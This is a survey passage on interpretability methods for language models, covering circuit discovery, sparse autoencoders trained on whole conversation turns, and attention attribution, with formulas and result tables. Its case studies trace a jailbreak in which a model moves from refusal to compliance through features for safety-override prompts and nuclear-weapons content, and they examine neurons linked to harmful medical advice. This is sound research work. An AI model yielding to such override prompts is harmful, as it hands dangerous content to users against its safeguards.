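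Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much the method of combining scores across positions matters in GPT-2 small. They ranked connections between the model's components by their scores on a task about names. Letting opposite signs cancel across positions, instead of adding absolute values, changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections. Taking the largest value instead of the absolute sum changed 17.5%. When the method stayed the same, rankings from different subsets of the data differed by less than 4%.

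Haklay and colleagues call the second effect overestimation, because a connection with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. That term seems too harsh for a long document, where small contributions can matter together, as in the legal-language example. The cancellation is harder to defend. For each span, it makes sense to report the signed sum, the absolute sum, and the largest contribution with its position. These three numbers distinguish all four spans in the table.

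### Comparing prompts of different lengths

A pattern in one graph may be peculiar to its prompt, so analysts want to compare graphs across many prompts. But the same absolute position can hold different kinds of words in different prompts. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "lasted" is the third word. If "Black Plague" replaces "war", "lasted" becomes the fourth word and every later word also shifts by one. Averaging over position 3 would then mix "lasted" with "Plague".

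Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that every prompt in a dataset contains in the same order. "War" and "Black Plague" both become the span "Subject". For an edge $e$ between two spans, the score is

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{e'\in f_x(e)} g_x(e').$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $f_x(e)$ contains the token-level edges between the two spans in prompt $x$, and $g_x$ gives the score of each edge. The method adds up the scores within each prompt and then averages the sums over prompts. If the edge from "war" scores 0.6 in one prompt and the edges from "Black" and "Plague" score 0.2 and 0.5 in another, the edge from "Subject" scores (0.6 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.65. The sum keeps the signs, so scores from two tokens in the same span can cancel.

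The nodes are attention heads, whole MLP layers, embeddings and logits, rather than transcoder features. The result is a circuit, a set of connections that should be enough for the model to perform a task. Each connection's score estimates how much the output would change if the connection carried its value from a different prompt. To build the circuit, the algorithm starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring connection into a node already in the circuit.

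Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts per task to find the circuits and another 500 to test them:

| Task | Example | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (Mary) | GPT-2 small, Llama-3-8B |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" (a number above 41) | GPT-2 small |
| Gender bias | Which profession "she" refers to, where the model gives the stereotyped answer | Llama-3-8B |

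Their main measure was how often the circuit predicted the same next token as the full model. Circuits that distinguished positions reached high agreement with far fewer edges than circuits that didn't, and on the greater-than task they needed orders of magnitude fewer. Part of this saving follows from the definitions, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each connection at every position. The saving is still real, since most of those copies turned out to be unnecessary.

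Writing a schema takes knowledge of the task and the model, so Haklay and colleagues also automated it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted three schemas from groups of five prompts, merged them into one and then labelled the spans in each prompt. In a second version, they also gave it the tokens that the studied model was most sensitive to, based on gradients. In the best of three runs, 92% to 100% of the labelled prompts followed the schema's rules, and the labels agreed with a person's 82% to 100% of the time. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't produce enough valid labels to use.

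With the sensitivity information, the automatic schemas led to circuits about as faithful as those from human schemas, and sometimes more faithful. The greater-than task shows why the information helped. The human schema and the informed automatic schema both split the first year into two spans, "17" and "41", and only "41" limits which numbers can follow. The uninformed schema put all four digits in one span, and its small circuits were less faithful, though its larger ones did better.

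The same summing formula would work for feature edges in attribution graphs, but nobody appears to have tested it. Different prompts often activate different features for the same concept, as with "during", so the analyst would have to group features by concept in addition to grouping tokens by span.

### Automated supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by the graph's edges, but no automated method could produce all the groupings they needed. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports that manual grouping can take one to two hours per graph. That is already slow for a ten-word prompt, and several newer methods are meant to replace manual grouping.

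*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by testing how each one behaves on a few related prompts. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes four or five of these probes, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then use each feature's activations to assign it one of four roles: detecting a particular word, detecting a family of related words, responding to a relation across the whole phrase, or promoting an output. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

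The probes can correct a mistaken first reading of what a feature does. One feature peaked on "is" in the Dallas prompt and looked like a detector for that word. On the probes it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", always shortly before "capital", so the rules labelled it as promoting "capital".

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the supernodes for one state and amplified those for another. The model switched to the other state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers and 4.2% for features chosen only by influence. The rate was 78% for questions about books, 42% for products and 19% for paintings. These are best-case rates, because for each pair they kept the best of seven combinations of supernodes and searched for an effective strength.

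The automatic groups could be compared with human-made ones only for Dallas. With Dallas as the target, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the human-made groups for 38. The automatic version also had higher completeness (0.83 against 0.70), but it included 458 features, compared with only 21 in the human-made version.

All of this evidence comes from Gemma-2-2B and short factual prompts, and the method would need adapting for long reasoning texts. It merges features by role and name, regardless of position, which would likely cause problems. If a contract mentions Texas in the second paragraph and again in the ninth, features from both mentions would end up in one "Texas" supernode, even if only one mention affected the answer.

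*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a simpler approach, in which GPT-5 mini sorts descriptions of the features into groups. The method found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. In a second test, another model saw only a group's description and tried to pick the group's member from ten features. It succeeded 81% of the time for groups made from the 50 most influential features and 67% of the time for human-made groups. Grouping cost about $0.60 for a graph with 585 features. However, the method ignores layers, token positions and edges, so its groups must be split further by span to show where in a document something happened.

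*ADAG*, by Arora and colleagues, keeps more information about position. Besides each neuron's contributions to the candidate outputs, it records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation. For two neurons, let $a$ be the similarity of their input contributions and $c$ the similarity of their output contributions, with negative values set to zero. Their overall similarity is the harmonic mean

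$$\frac{2ac}{a+c}.$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. With $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, it is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If the neurons push the outputs in opposite directions, $c$ is zero and so is the harmonic mean. The clustering therefore almost always follows the same-sign rule. On the capitals task with 16 clusters, 0.1% of neuron pairs within a cluster had completely opposite output effects, compared with 14.4% for standard k-means clustering.

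Arora and colleagues compare neurons within each prompt and then average the similarities over prompts, so they don't have to align positions. They applied this to more than 150 variants of a prompt, several sentences long, that sometimes led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. Switching off clusters of neurons changed how often the model gave harmful answers, but not always in the direction their labels implied. Switching off a cluster of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate from 28% to 88%, as expected, but switching off "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%.

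### When order matters within a span

Merging a span removes the separate positions and the edges between them, which can hide the difference between sentences that contain the same words. For example, "Alice owes Bob" and "Bob owes Alice" name different debtors, but if the features for Alice, Bob and debt are about equally active in both sentences, the two spans can have nearly the same totals. In the "Kowalczyk" example, merging removes the edges through which the first part of the name activates the later parts.

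A schema has a similar problem when the spans change order. In the indirect-object task, some prompts begin with "Mary and John" and others with "John and Mary". Haklay and colleagues had to treat these as two datasets with separate schemas, because an edge from one name to the other would point in opposite directions. They could have put both names in one span, but this would have mixed the signals from the person giving the drink and the person receiving it.

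Smaller spans avoid much of this loss. When Haklay and colleagues gave Claude the sensitivity information, they told it to put any token that mattered in many prompts into its own span. The same rule suits a single long document, where names, numbers and negations with large contributions can each have their own span while the text around them is merged.

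## Using features that describe a whole span of text

Merging nodes after building a graph can combine only features that were active at individual tokens. A concept may be faintly present throughout a message but never strong enough at any one token to activate its feature, so the graph has no node for it. Der and colleagues train features on the average internal state over a conversation turn, which is one complete message from the user or the assistant. Each feature has one activation per turn, so it needs only one node per layer for each turn, however long the turn is.

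### Averaging first, then looking for features

These turn-averaged features come from a sparse autoencoder. An SAE describes a state $\mathbf{h}$ of the model as a sum of a few features and rebuilds the same state from them:

$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets all but the largest activations to zero, and training minimises the difference between $\mathbf{h}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$. Unlike a transcoder, an SAE leaves out the MLP layers' computation.

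The turn-averaged version keeps these equations and changes the input. For a turn $T$ with $|T|$ tokens, it encodes and reconstructs the mean state

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_T = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathbf{h}_t .$$

Averaging over a turn shrinks the contribution of anything that appears at only a few tokens. Suppose a turn has 25 tokens, a flattering tone contributes 1.5 at every token, and one unusual word contributes 10 at a single token. If a feature needs at least 2.0 to be active at a token, a per-token SAE detects only the word. In the mean state, the tone still contributes 1.5, but the word contributes only 10 / 25 = 0.4, so a turn-averaged SAE with a cutoff of 1.0 detects only the tone. Summing the per-token SAE's activations afterwards would not recover the tone, because its activation is zero at every token.

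Der and colleagues trained their SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, using a public dataset of a million chatbot conversations. Each SAE has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active on average. For attribution graphs, they trained SAEs at layers 6, 11, 16 and 21 on both user and assistant turns. An SAE trained only on assistant turns reconstructed user turns 1.5 to 3 times worse. An analyst should therefore check what kind of text an SAE was trained on before using it on a whole conversation.

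They also trained a nested SAE, which learns turn-level and token-level features together. It has the same total size, divided into two halves of 16,384 features. One loss trains the SAE to reconstruct the state at each token, and an equally weighted second loss trains the inner half to reconstruct the turn's mean state. The inner half therefore tends to learn what persists through a turn, while the outer half learns token-specific detail. In a graph, the nested SAE encodes each token separately, and the edge formula then averages over the turn.

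### Better summaries, weaker identification

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give an example in which the assistant says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The most active per-token features concern digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged feature relates to incorrect answers in number puzzles. An analyst looking for mistakes or bad behaviour in a long transcript wants this second kind of description.

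To test this more broadly, the researchers gave lists of feature descriptions to a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the discrimination test, the judge used one list to pick the right turn out of ten. In the coverage test, it compared two lists and chose the one that better matched a summary of the turn. For the SAEs that encode tokens, the researchers ranked features by either the sum or the maximum of their activations:

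| Features | Discrimination | Coverage, average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on discrimination. Per-token features score highest because a rare word or phrase is often enough to identify a turn. Turn-averaged features lose much of that detail but describe more of the turn's general character.

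The 87.9% average overstates the advantage over ordinary features because it includes easy wins against the nested lists. Against the per-token features ranked by maximum, the turn-averaged ones won 79.7% of the time. The summaries also favour turn-averaged features, because they cover 24 general properties such as tone, intent and audience, and the model writing them was told not to quote or paraphrase the turn. The results also depend on the judge. When the researchers supplied the beginning of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control its format, the turn-averaged win rate fell to 49.1%, no better than chance. Two setups with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave win rates of 62.7% and 82.7%. Turn-averaged features also scored highest on a separate measure based on text similarity, but the scores were close, ranging from 0.617 to 0.663.

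### Edges between turns

For a source feature $A$ in turn $T_A$ and a target feature $B$ in turn $T_B$, the edge weight is

$$W_{A\to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t\in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,(\hat{\mathbf{d}}_A\cdot \mathbf{g}_t).$$

Here $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the source's activation at token $t$ and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_A$ is its decoder vector, scaled to length 1. The vector $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient of the target's mean preactivation over its turn:

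$$\mathbf{g}_t = \frac{1}{|T_B|}\sum_{s\in T_B}\left(\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_s^{L_B}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_t^{L_A}}\right)^{\!\top}\hat{\mathbf{d}}_B ,$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the two layers. One backward pass, started from all the target turn's tokens at once, gives $\mathbf{g}_t$ for every earlier token. A turn-averaged feature has the same activation $a_A$ throughout its turn, so the edge becomes $a_A$ times the average of $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_A\cdot\mathbf{g}_t$. For per-token and nested features, the activation varies from token to token.

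Dividing by $|T_B|$ follows from the target's definition as an average over its turn. Der and colleagues chose to divide by $|T_A|$ as well, so that edge weights wouldn't depend on the length of the source turn. As a result, a short turn can outrank a long one that has a larger total effect. To find how much a whole system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) contributed, an analyst should multiply its edge weights by its length.

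These edges also differ from those in a transcoder graph because they include effects that pass through the layers in between. The formula takes the full derivative from one layer to another, so an edge from layer 6 to layer 16 includes effects that pass through layer 11. The graph also shows those effects as an edge from layer 6 to layer 11 followed by one from layer 11 to layer 16. If the software uses the formula as written, summing influence over all paths counts some effects more than once, and the edges into a feature no longer add up to its preactivation.

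The saving in size is large. For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens in total, with 128 active features at each of four layers, the numbers of feature nodes are:

$$\text{per turn: } 10\times4\times128 = 5{,}120 \qquad\qquad \text{per token: } 250\times4\times128 = 128{,}000.$$

The number of nodes falls by a factor of 25, the average number of tokens per turn. A matrix with one entry for every ordered pair of nodes shrinks by a factor of 625, from about 66 GB to 105 MB at 32 bits per entry. Compute falls by less because, although there are 25 times fewer backward passes, each one still covers all 250 tokens. Very long conversations therefore still take a lot of compute.

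### Finding the relevant paragraph of a system prompt

Der and colleagues tested whether such graphs can identify which instruction a model is using. They wrote a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and treated every paragraph as a turn. They then asked eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. For each question they calculated the target paragraph's share of all the attribution coming from the system prompt, and compared it with the share under a neutral request to write a few sentences. With turn-averaged features, the results were:

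| Question | Relevant instruction | Share with neutral request | Increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's name and creator | Identity | 20.2% | 1.8 |
| A user who feels hopeless | Give a crisis hotline number | 6.2% | 1.0 |
| 347 multiplied by 28 | Show the working | 6.2% | 0.8 |
| The coming election | Avoid politics | 8.5% | 0.6 |
| The Olympics in August 2025 | State the knowledge cutoff | 5.1% | 0.5 |
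| A carbonara recipe | Decline to discuss cooking | 9.1% | 0.5 |
| A sonnet about the sea | Offer a haiku | 4.4% | 0.4 |
| Fish near coral reefs | Expertise in marine biology | 13.8% | 0.3 |

The share rose in all eight cases. It also rose with per-token and nested features, and the increases across all three types of SAE ranged from 0.3 to 1.9 points. If each share were equally likely to rise or fall, all eight would rise by chance once in 256 times, so the signal is probably real.

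The signal is weak, though. When the user asks for 347 multiplied by 28, the paragraph on showing the working accounts for 7.0% of the system prompt's attribution, less than the 8.3% that an equal split among the 12 paragraphs would give it. An analyst who ranked the paragraphs in that one graph would probably overlook it. The comparison with a neutral request is therefore essential, but an increase in the target paragraph's share doesn't show that it rose more than the other eleven. Turn-averaged features were also no more accurate here than per-token ones, though they did make the graph smaller.

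### A conversation that breaks down over 14 turns

In a second case study, Der and colleagues traced a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refuses a user's requests, then complies and finally produces repetitive nonsense. The complete graph had 7,239 nodes. It had 10.4 million edges because almost every feature connects to every later-layer feature in the same or a later turn. There are 6 pairs of layers and 105 pairs of turns (counting each turn paired with itself). Each combination of a layer pair and a turn pair has 128 × 128 edges, which gives 10.3 million in total.

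Pruning at the default thresholds left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, still far too many to read. The researchers therefore built a smaller graph by hand. Starting from the nonsense output, they followed the strongest edges backwards and grouped similar features into supernodes. They found this chain:

- Layer 21: repetitive or degenerate text
- Layer 16: prompts that try to override an AI system's safety rules
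- Layer 11: the design and history of nuclear weapons
- Layer 6: standard disclaimers about AI safety and limitations, in earlier turns

In the per-token version, the researchers found no feature specific to such adversarial prompts. Tracing back from the repetition led them to features for chemical compound names and for JSON, a data format, neither of which helps explain the output.

The turn-averaged chain is easier to understand but not necessarily correct. It comes from one conversation and a series of manual choices, and a researcher who expects a jailbreak to matter may be more likely to follow an edge with that label. Changing the adversarial-prompt feature and having the model regenerate its last turn would test the chain directly.

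### How well the edges predict interventions

Der and colleagues did test individual edges on a larger scale. They used 300 conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns, and took the 40 strongest edges between layers in every graph. For each edge, they added the source feature's decoder vector, scaled to length 1, to the model's state at every token of the source turn, and measured the change in the target's preactivation. They made 36,000 interventions across three types of SAE.

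In every graph, at least 95% of the edges correctly predicted the direction of the change. Their sizes also correlated with the measured changes for all three types of SAE. Per-token features had the best rank correlation, nested features had the best linear correlation, and turn-averaged features were weaker on both. Correlations fell as conversations got longer. Der and colleagues attribute this to nonlinear effects, which build up over more text and which a gradient can't capture.

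The test may explain part of the decline. The edge weight is divided by the length of the source turn and multiplied by the source's activation, but the intervention's effect is scaled by neither. Suppose two source turns have 10 and 100 tokens, and both have a feature activation of 5 and an average $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_A\cdot\mathbf{g}_t$ of 0.02. Both edges are 0.1, but the intervention changes the target by about 0.2 for the shorter turn and 2.0 for the longer one. Turn lengths can vary more in a conversation with more turns. Because the test covers only the strongest edges, it also doesn't show whether weak edges have weak effects.

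Predicting a preactivation is easier than predicting whether a feature will be active. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied SAEs that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each token, in models of 70 and 160 million parameters. Removing one feature changed which features the next SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. In one pair of SAEs, a graph that kept the original selection had a median error equal to 74% of the true change in activations. Selecting the features again from the predicted scores reduced this error to 12%, but made predictions of the model's output worse on a grammar task. Li did not study turn averages, but the result is a reason not to assume that a graph that predicts a preactivation accurately also predicts its later effects accurately.

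The SAEs ranked differently on completeness and replacement scores, which measure how much of the graph avoids error nodes. At every conversation length, the nested SAE scored highest on both, followed by the per-token SAE and then the turn-averaged one. The nested SAE therefore looks like the better choice for tracing computation, even though its features described a turn least fully and the turn-averaged features described it most fully.

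Both scores rose with conversation length, while the correlations with interventions fell. Der and colleagues suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that token embeddings may matter less in them, but they tested neither idea. A higher score on a longer conversation doesn't necessarily mean that the graph's edges are more accurate, because both scores are calculated from those edges.

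### When a whole turn is the wrong unit

A turn-averaged feature fits when an effect is spread fairly evenly over the turn, as with a language, a tone or a persistent topic. It fits badly when one name, number or negation decides the answer. Suppose a concept has an activation of 10 at one token of a 20-token turn and zero elsewhere, and the target depends on that token only, with a gradient term $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_A\cdot\mathbf{g}_t$ of 0.4. The two kinds of edge are

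$$\text{per-token: } \tfrac{1}{20}\times 10\times 0.4 = 0.2 \qquad\qquad \text{turn-averaged: } 0.5\times\tfrac{0.4}{20} = 0.01.$$

The turn-averaged edge is 20 times smaller because averaging the activation and the gradient separately over the turn loses the fact that they coincide at one token. The feature might then fall below the cutoff and disappear. *Tokengeist* (2026), a method for tracing which earlier turns influenced a later one, scores each turn by its strongest sentence, which avoids this kind of dilution.

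Turns that mix different kinds of content are another problem. If a user pastes a 2,990-token contract and adds a 10-token question, the question makes up 0.3% of the mean state. The analyst can treat the question and each clause as separate spans, as Der and colleagues did with the paragraphs of the system prompt. Longer spans seem to work too. The turn-averaged SAE still found the main subjects of a financial document and a computer graphics paper, including some that the per-token SAE missed. These documents were each 27,000 to 30,000 tokens long, about 150 times the length of an average training turn, but the researchers picked them by hand from about 50.

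Averaging also removes the order of events within a turn. In the rhyming couplet that Claude completed with "rabbit", the plan at the newline and the rhyme at the end of the line belong to the same assistant turn. A turn-level graph could show that rabbit-related features were active, but not that the plan came before the words leading up to the rhyme. For questions about order, a turn-level graph is more useful as a first step, to find which turns matter before building a token-level graph that is detailed only for those turns.

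Features can also describe units between a token and a turn. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) uses single reasoning steps and gives the SAE the preceding steps as context, so that its features concentrate on what each step adds. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged the states of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. In a random sample of features, 34.8% represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a per-token SAE. But they argue that training an SAE to reconstruct an average still rewards it for capturing wording and formatting that survive the averaging. They therefore trained another SAE to predict the average state of a neighbouring chunk, and it was better at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. This second SAE would be harder to use in an attribution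 graph, which needs features that add up to the model's state in the chunk itself.

### Temporal sparse autoencoders

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep a separate set of activations for every token but train some features to change slowly. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and add a loss that makes these features' activations similar at neighbouring tokens. If $\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}$ contains the high-level activations at token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ measures the similarity of two vectors, the main term for that text is

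$$-\log\frac{\exp s(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_j \exp s(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(j)})}.$$

The loss is small when the activations resemble those at the previous token of the same text more than those in other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, activations that never changed would also give a small loss. The remaining 80% of the features do not have this constraint and learn mostly grammar and word-specific detail.

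On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the high-level features changed less from token to token than those of a comparable SAE (0.10 against 0.15 on a measure of abrupt changes). Both SAEs explained 75% of the variance in the model's states. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts together, each text activated different features, though some stayed active after their text had ended. In a span-based graph, these lingering features could make a later passage appear to contain an earlier topic.

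Temporal SAEs still give each token its own nodes, so they don't reduce the number of nodes. They could make it safer to merge nodes afterwards, because averaging a feature over a span loses little if its activation barely changes there. They also keep token positions, so an analyst can return from a span to the exact word. Their features may depend on particular words more than those of a chunk-averaged SAE do. When Wang and colleagues removed cue words such as "wait" from passages in which someone changes plan, their chunk-averaged SAE still detected 66% of the passages, while a Temporal SAE and an ordinary per-token SAE each detected under 5%.

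## Finding out why attention moved information between positions

A node's effect can reach a later position only through attention, whether the node represents one token or a whole turn. A standard attribution graph freezes the attention patterns, so it can show that an answer drew on paragraph 7 of a contract, but not why the model attended to that paragraph rather than another. It also adds together the contributions of all the attention heads, which hides which heads carried the information.

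Attribution graphs don't show why attention moved information between positions, and Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this made their graphs "essentially useless". For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to the "Sally" logit, so it shows that the model copied the name. It doesn't show that the model chose that name by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt".

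The graph for the World War II question has the same problem. It traces the answer "B" back to option B but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues could only guess how the "correct answer" features directed attention.

In the first example, a reader can fill the gap by guessing, since "Sally" is the only name in the text. In a document with thirty names, choosing the right one may be most of what the model has to do. The model also needs a larger difference in attention scores to pick one position out of many. If every other position scores 0, a position needs a score of 4.4 to receive 90% of the attention among 10 positions, and 9.8 among 2,000. A frozen graph leaves out whatever produced that score.

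### Breaking an attention score into pairs of features

A head computes a score for every pair of positions before it converts the scores into attention weights. The query position is where the information would arrive, and the key position is where it would come from. If $\mathbf{x}_q$ and $\mathbf{x}_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions, the score is, up to a constant factor,

$$S(q,k) = \mathbf{x}_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k ,$$

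where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for each head. Kamath and colleagues use this formula to explain attention in terms of features. They train SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each state is a sum of active features, a bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

$$S(q,k) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\; \mathbf{v}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{v}_j \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error},$$

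where $a_i^q$ and $a_j^k$ are the activations of feature $i$ at the query and feature $j$ at the key, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are their decoder vectors. The terms add up exactly to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this a QK attribution, and they sort its terms by size to find the pairs that matter most.

Suppose a query feature has an activation of 4, a key feature has an activation of 5, and $\mathbf{v}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\mathbf{v}_j$ is 0.1. The pair adds 4 × 5 × 0.1 = 2.0 to the score. Removing either feature removes all of the 2.0, so it makes no sense to split the credit between them.

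The number of feature pairs is the main practical difficulty. With 100 active features at each position, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 feature pairs for each head and each pair of positions. The last token of a 2,000-token prompt can attend to 2,000 positions, which gives 20 million feature pairs per head. Covering every query position gives about 20 billion. Doubling the number of active features at each position quadruples these counts.

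Totaling each feature's pairs shortens the list. The total for query feature $i$ is $a_i^q\,\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}W_{QK}\mathbf{x}_k$, which the software can compute without listing the pairs. This leaves 100 totals per side instead of 10,000 pairs. But a feature that adds 3 with one partner and subtracts 3 with another has a total of zero, so the analyst should still look at the individual pairs for the heads that matter.

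### Finding the heads that carried an edge

To know which heads matter, the analyst has to divide each edge among them. This is hard in a transcoder graph because an edge can span many layers and pass through a different head in each one. With 12 heads per layer, a signal can pass through any one of them or stay where it is, so it has 13 options at every layer. That gives 2,197 routes over three layers and about 138 billion over ten, without counting the positions the signal could visit on the way.

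Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing edges only between SAE features in adjacent layers. Several heads in the same layer can still contribute to one edge, but an edge can no longer pass through a chain of heads in different layers. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ at positions $p_s$ and $p_t$, the contribution of head $h$ is

$$a_s\, a_t\,\left(\mathbf{v}_t^{\top}\, OV_h\, \mathbf{v}_s\right)\,\alpha^h_{p_s\to p_t},$$

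where $OV_h$ is the head's output-value map and $\alpha^h$ its attention weight. They call this the head loading. The analyst can then examine the QK attributions of the heads with the highest loadings at those two positions. In Kamath and colleagues' interface, each edge between positions comes with its head loadings, which lead to the matching list of feature pairs.

When SAEs replace transcoders, edges that pass through an MLP layer are no longer linear, so they may hold only for very small changes to the prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried two approaches that put features on the attention layers, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

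### Case studies

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method finds two stages. At the first mention, some heads copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where a feature then records that the previous token was "Aunt". These heads respond mainly to a first name at the query position and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the key position. At the second "Aunt", a few heads attend back to "Sally". Their scores come partly from a general tendency to attend to names and partly from features for the names of aunts and uncles.

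To test the second stage, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from the scores of the heads with high loadings. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This required changing about 3% to 10% of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, probably because later heads otherwise compensate for the ones that stop attending. The researchers ignored information about position, which would matter in a text with several aunts, where the model may need to pick the most recent one.

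A single attention score can also combine several independent matches. If the prompt names "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature at the query pairs with a feature for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles pair with each other. Pairs that mix the two matches contribute little. An analyst who stopped at the largest pair would miss the other match.

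In the multiple-choice prompt, the important heads respond to "correct answer" features at the key position. These heads tend to attend to correct answers even without any particular feature at the query, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Lowering the "correct answer" features on option B and raising them on A or C confirmed their role. But Kamath and colleagues could only partly explain why the features were active on 1945. The activation seems to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war combined with features for the question, but error nodes hide the inputs from other positions.

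The most surprising case is a question about whether a banana is yellow. Two groups of heads compare the stated colour with "banana" directly. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits and activates a feature for plausible properties, while the other attends to it when the colour doesn't fit and activates a feature for contradictory statements. The features at "banana" are similar in both cases, so a graph without head loadings wouldn't show why the answers are opposite.

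Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed where they attended and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved similarly on sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that the model first computed the answer.

### Competition between positions

An attention score means little by itself, because the head converts the scores for all positions into weights with a softmax:

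$$\alpha_{q,k} = \frac{e^{S(q,k)}}{\sum_j e^{S(q,j)}} .$$

As with output logits, adding the same amount at every position doesn't change the result. A feature pair's effect depends on how much it adds at one position compared with the others, and on how many other positions there are.

Suppose a text contains the names "Sally" and "Bob" and some other words. One feature pair adds 4 to the score of any name, and a second pair adds 2 to the name of an aunt or uncle. "Sally" then has a score of 6, "Bob" has 4 and every other word has 0. The attention on "Sally" is:

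| Feature pairs present | 1 other word | 2,000 other words |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 88% | 16% |
| Only the pair for aunts and uncles | 79% | 0.4% |
| Only the pair for any name | 50% | 2.6% |

In the short text, the pair for aunts and uncles matters more because it separates "Sally" from "Bob", although it adds only half as much to the score. In the long text, the pair for any name matters more because it separates both names from 2,000 other words. The contributions to the score of "Sally" are identical in the two texts, so the QK attribution for that position alone isn't enough to determine which pair matters more.

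Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method gives the attributions at every position, including negative ones that lower a score, but the analyst has to search them by hand to find why a head did not attend elsewhere. On a long prompt, the analyst can reasonably start by comparing the chosen position with the few highest-scoring alternatives. That comparison would miss the combined effect of thousands of low-scoring positions, so the analyst should also check how much attention they receive in total.

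### Tracing attention without trained features

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take the whole softmax into account from the start. Their method, ACC++, needs one run of the model and no trained features. It works as follows:

1. Choose a head and two positions between which it attends strongly.
2. Divide the state at the query position into the outputs of the earlier heads and MLP layers and the token embedding.
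3. Divide each output again along the directions to which the head's QK matrix responds, its singular vectors. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight, and remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold.

The method treats the key position the same way, then repeats the steps for the heads that produced the selected signals. Since it keeps the state at the other position whole, it doesn't have to list feature pairs. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has about 144 components and 64 directions, which give roughly 9,200 candidates at the query position.

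Franco and colleagues compared ACC++ with an earlier version, ACC, that used a linear approximation of attention. On the indirect-object task, where the model has to name the person who receives something, the average graphs were:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable signals, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
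| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

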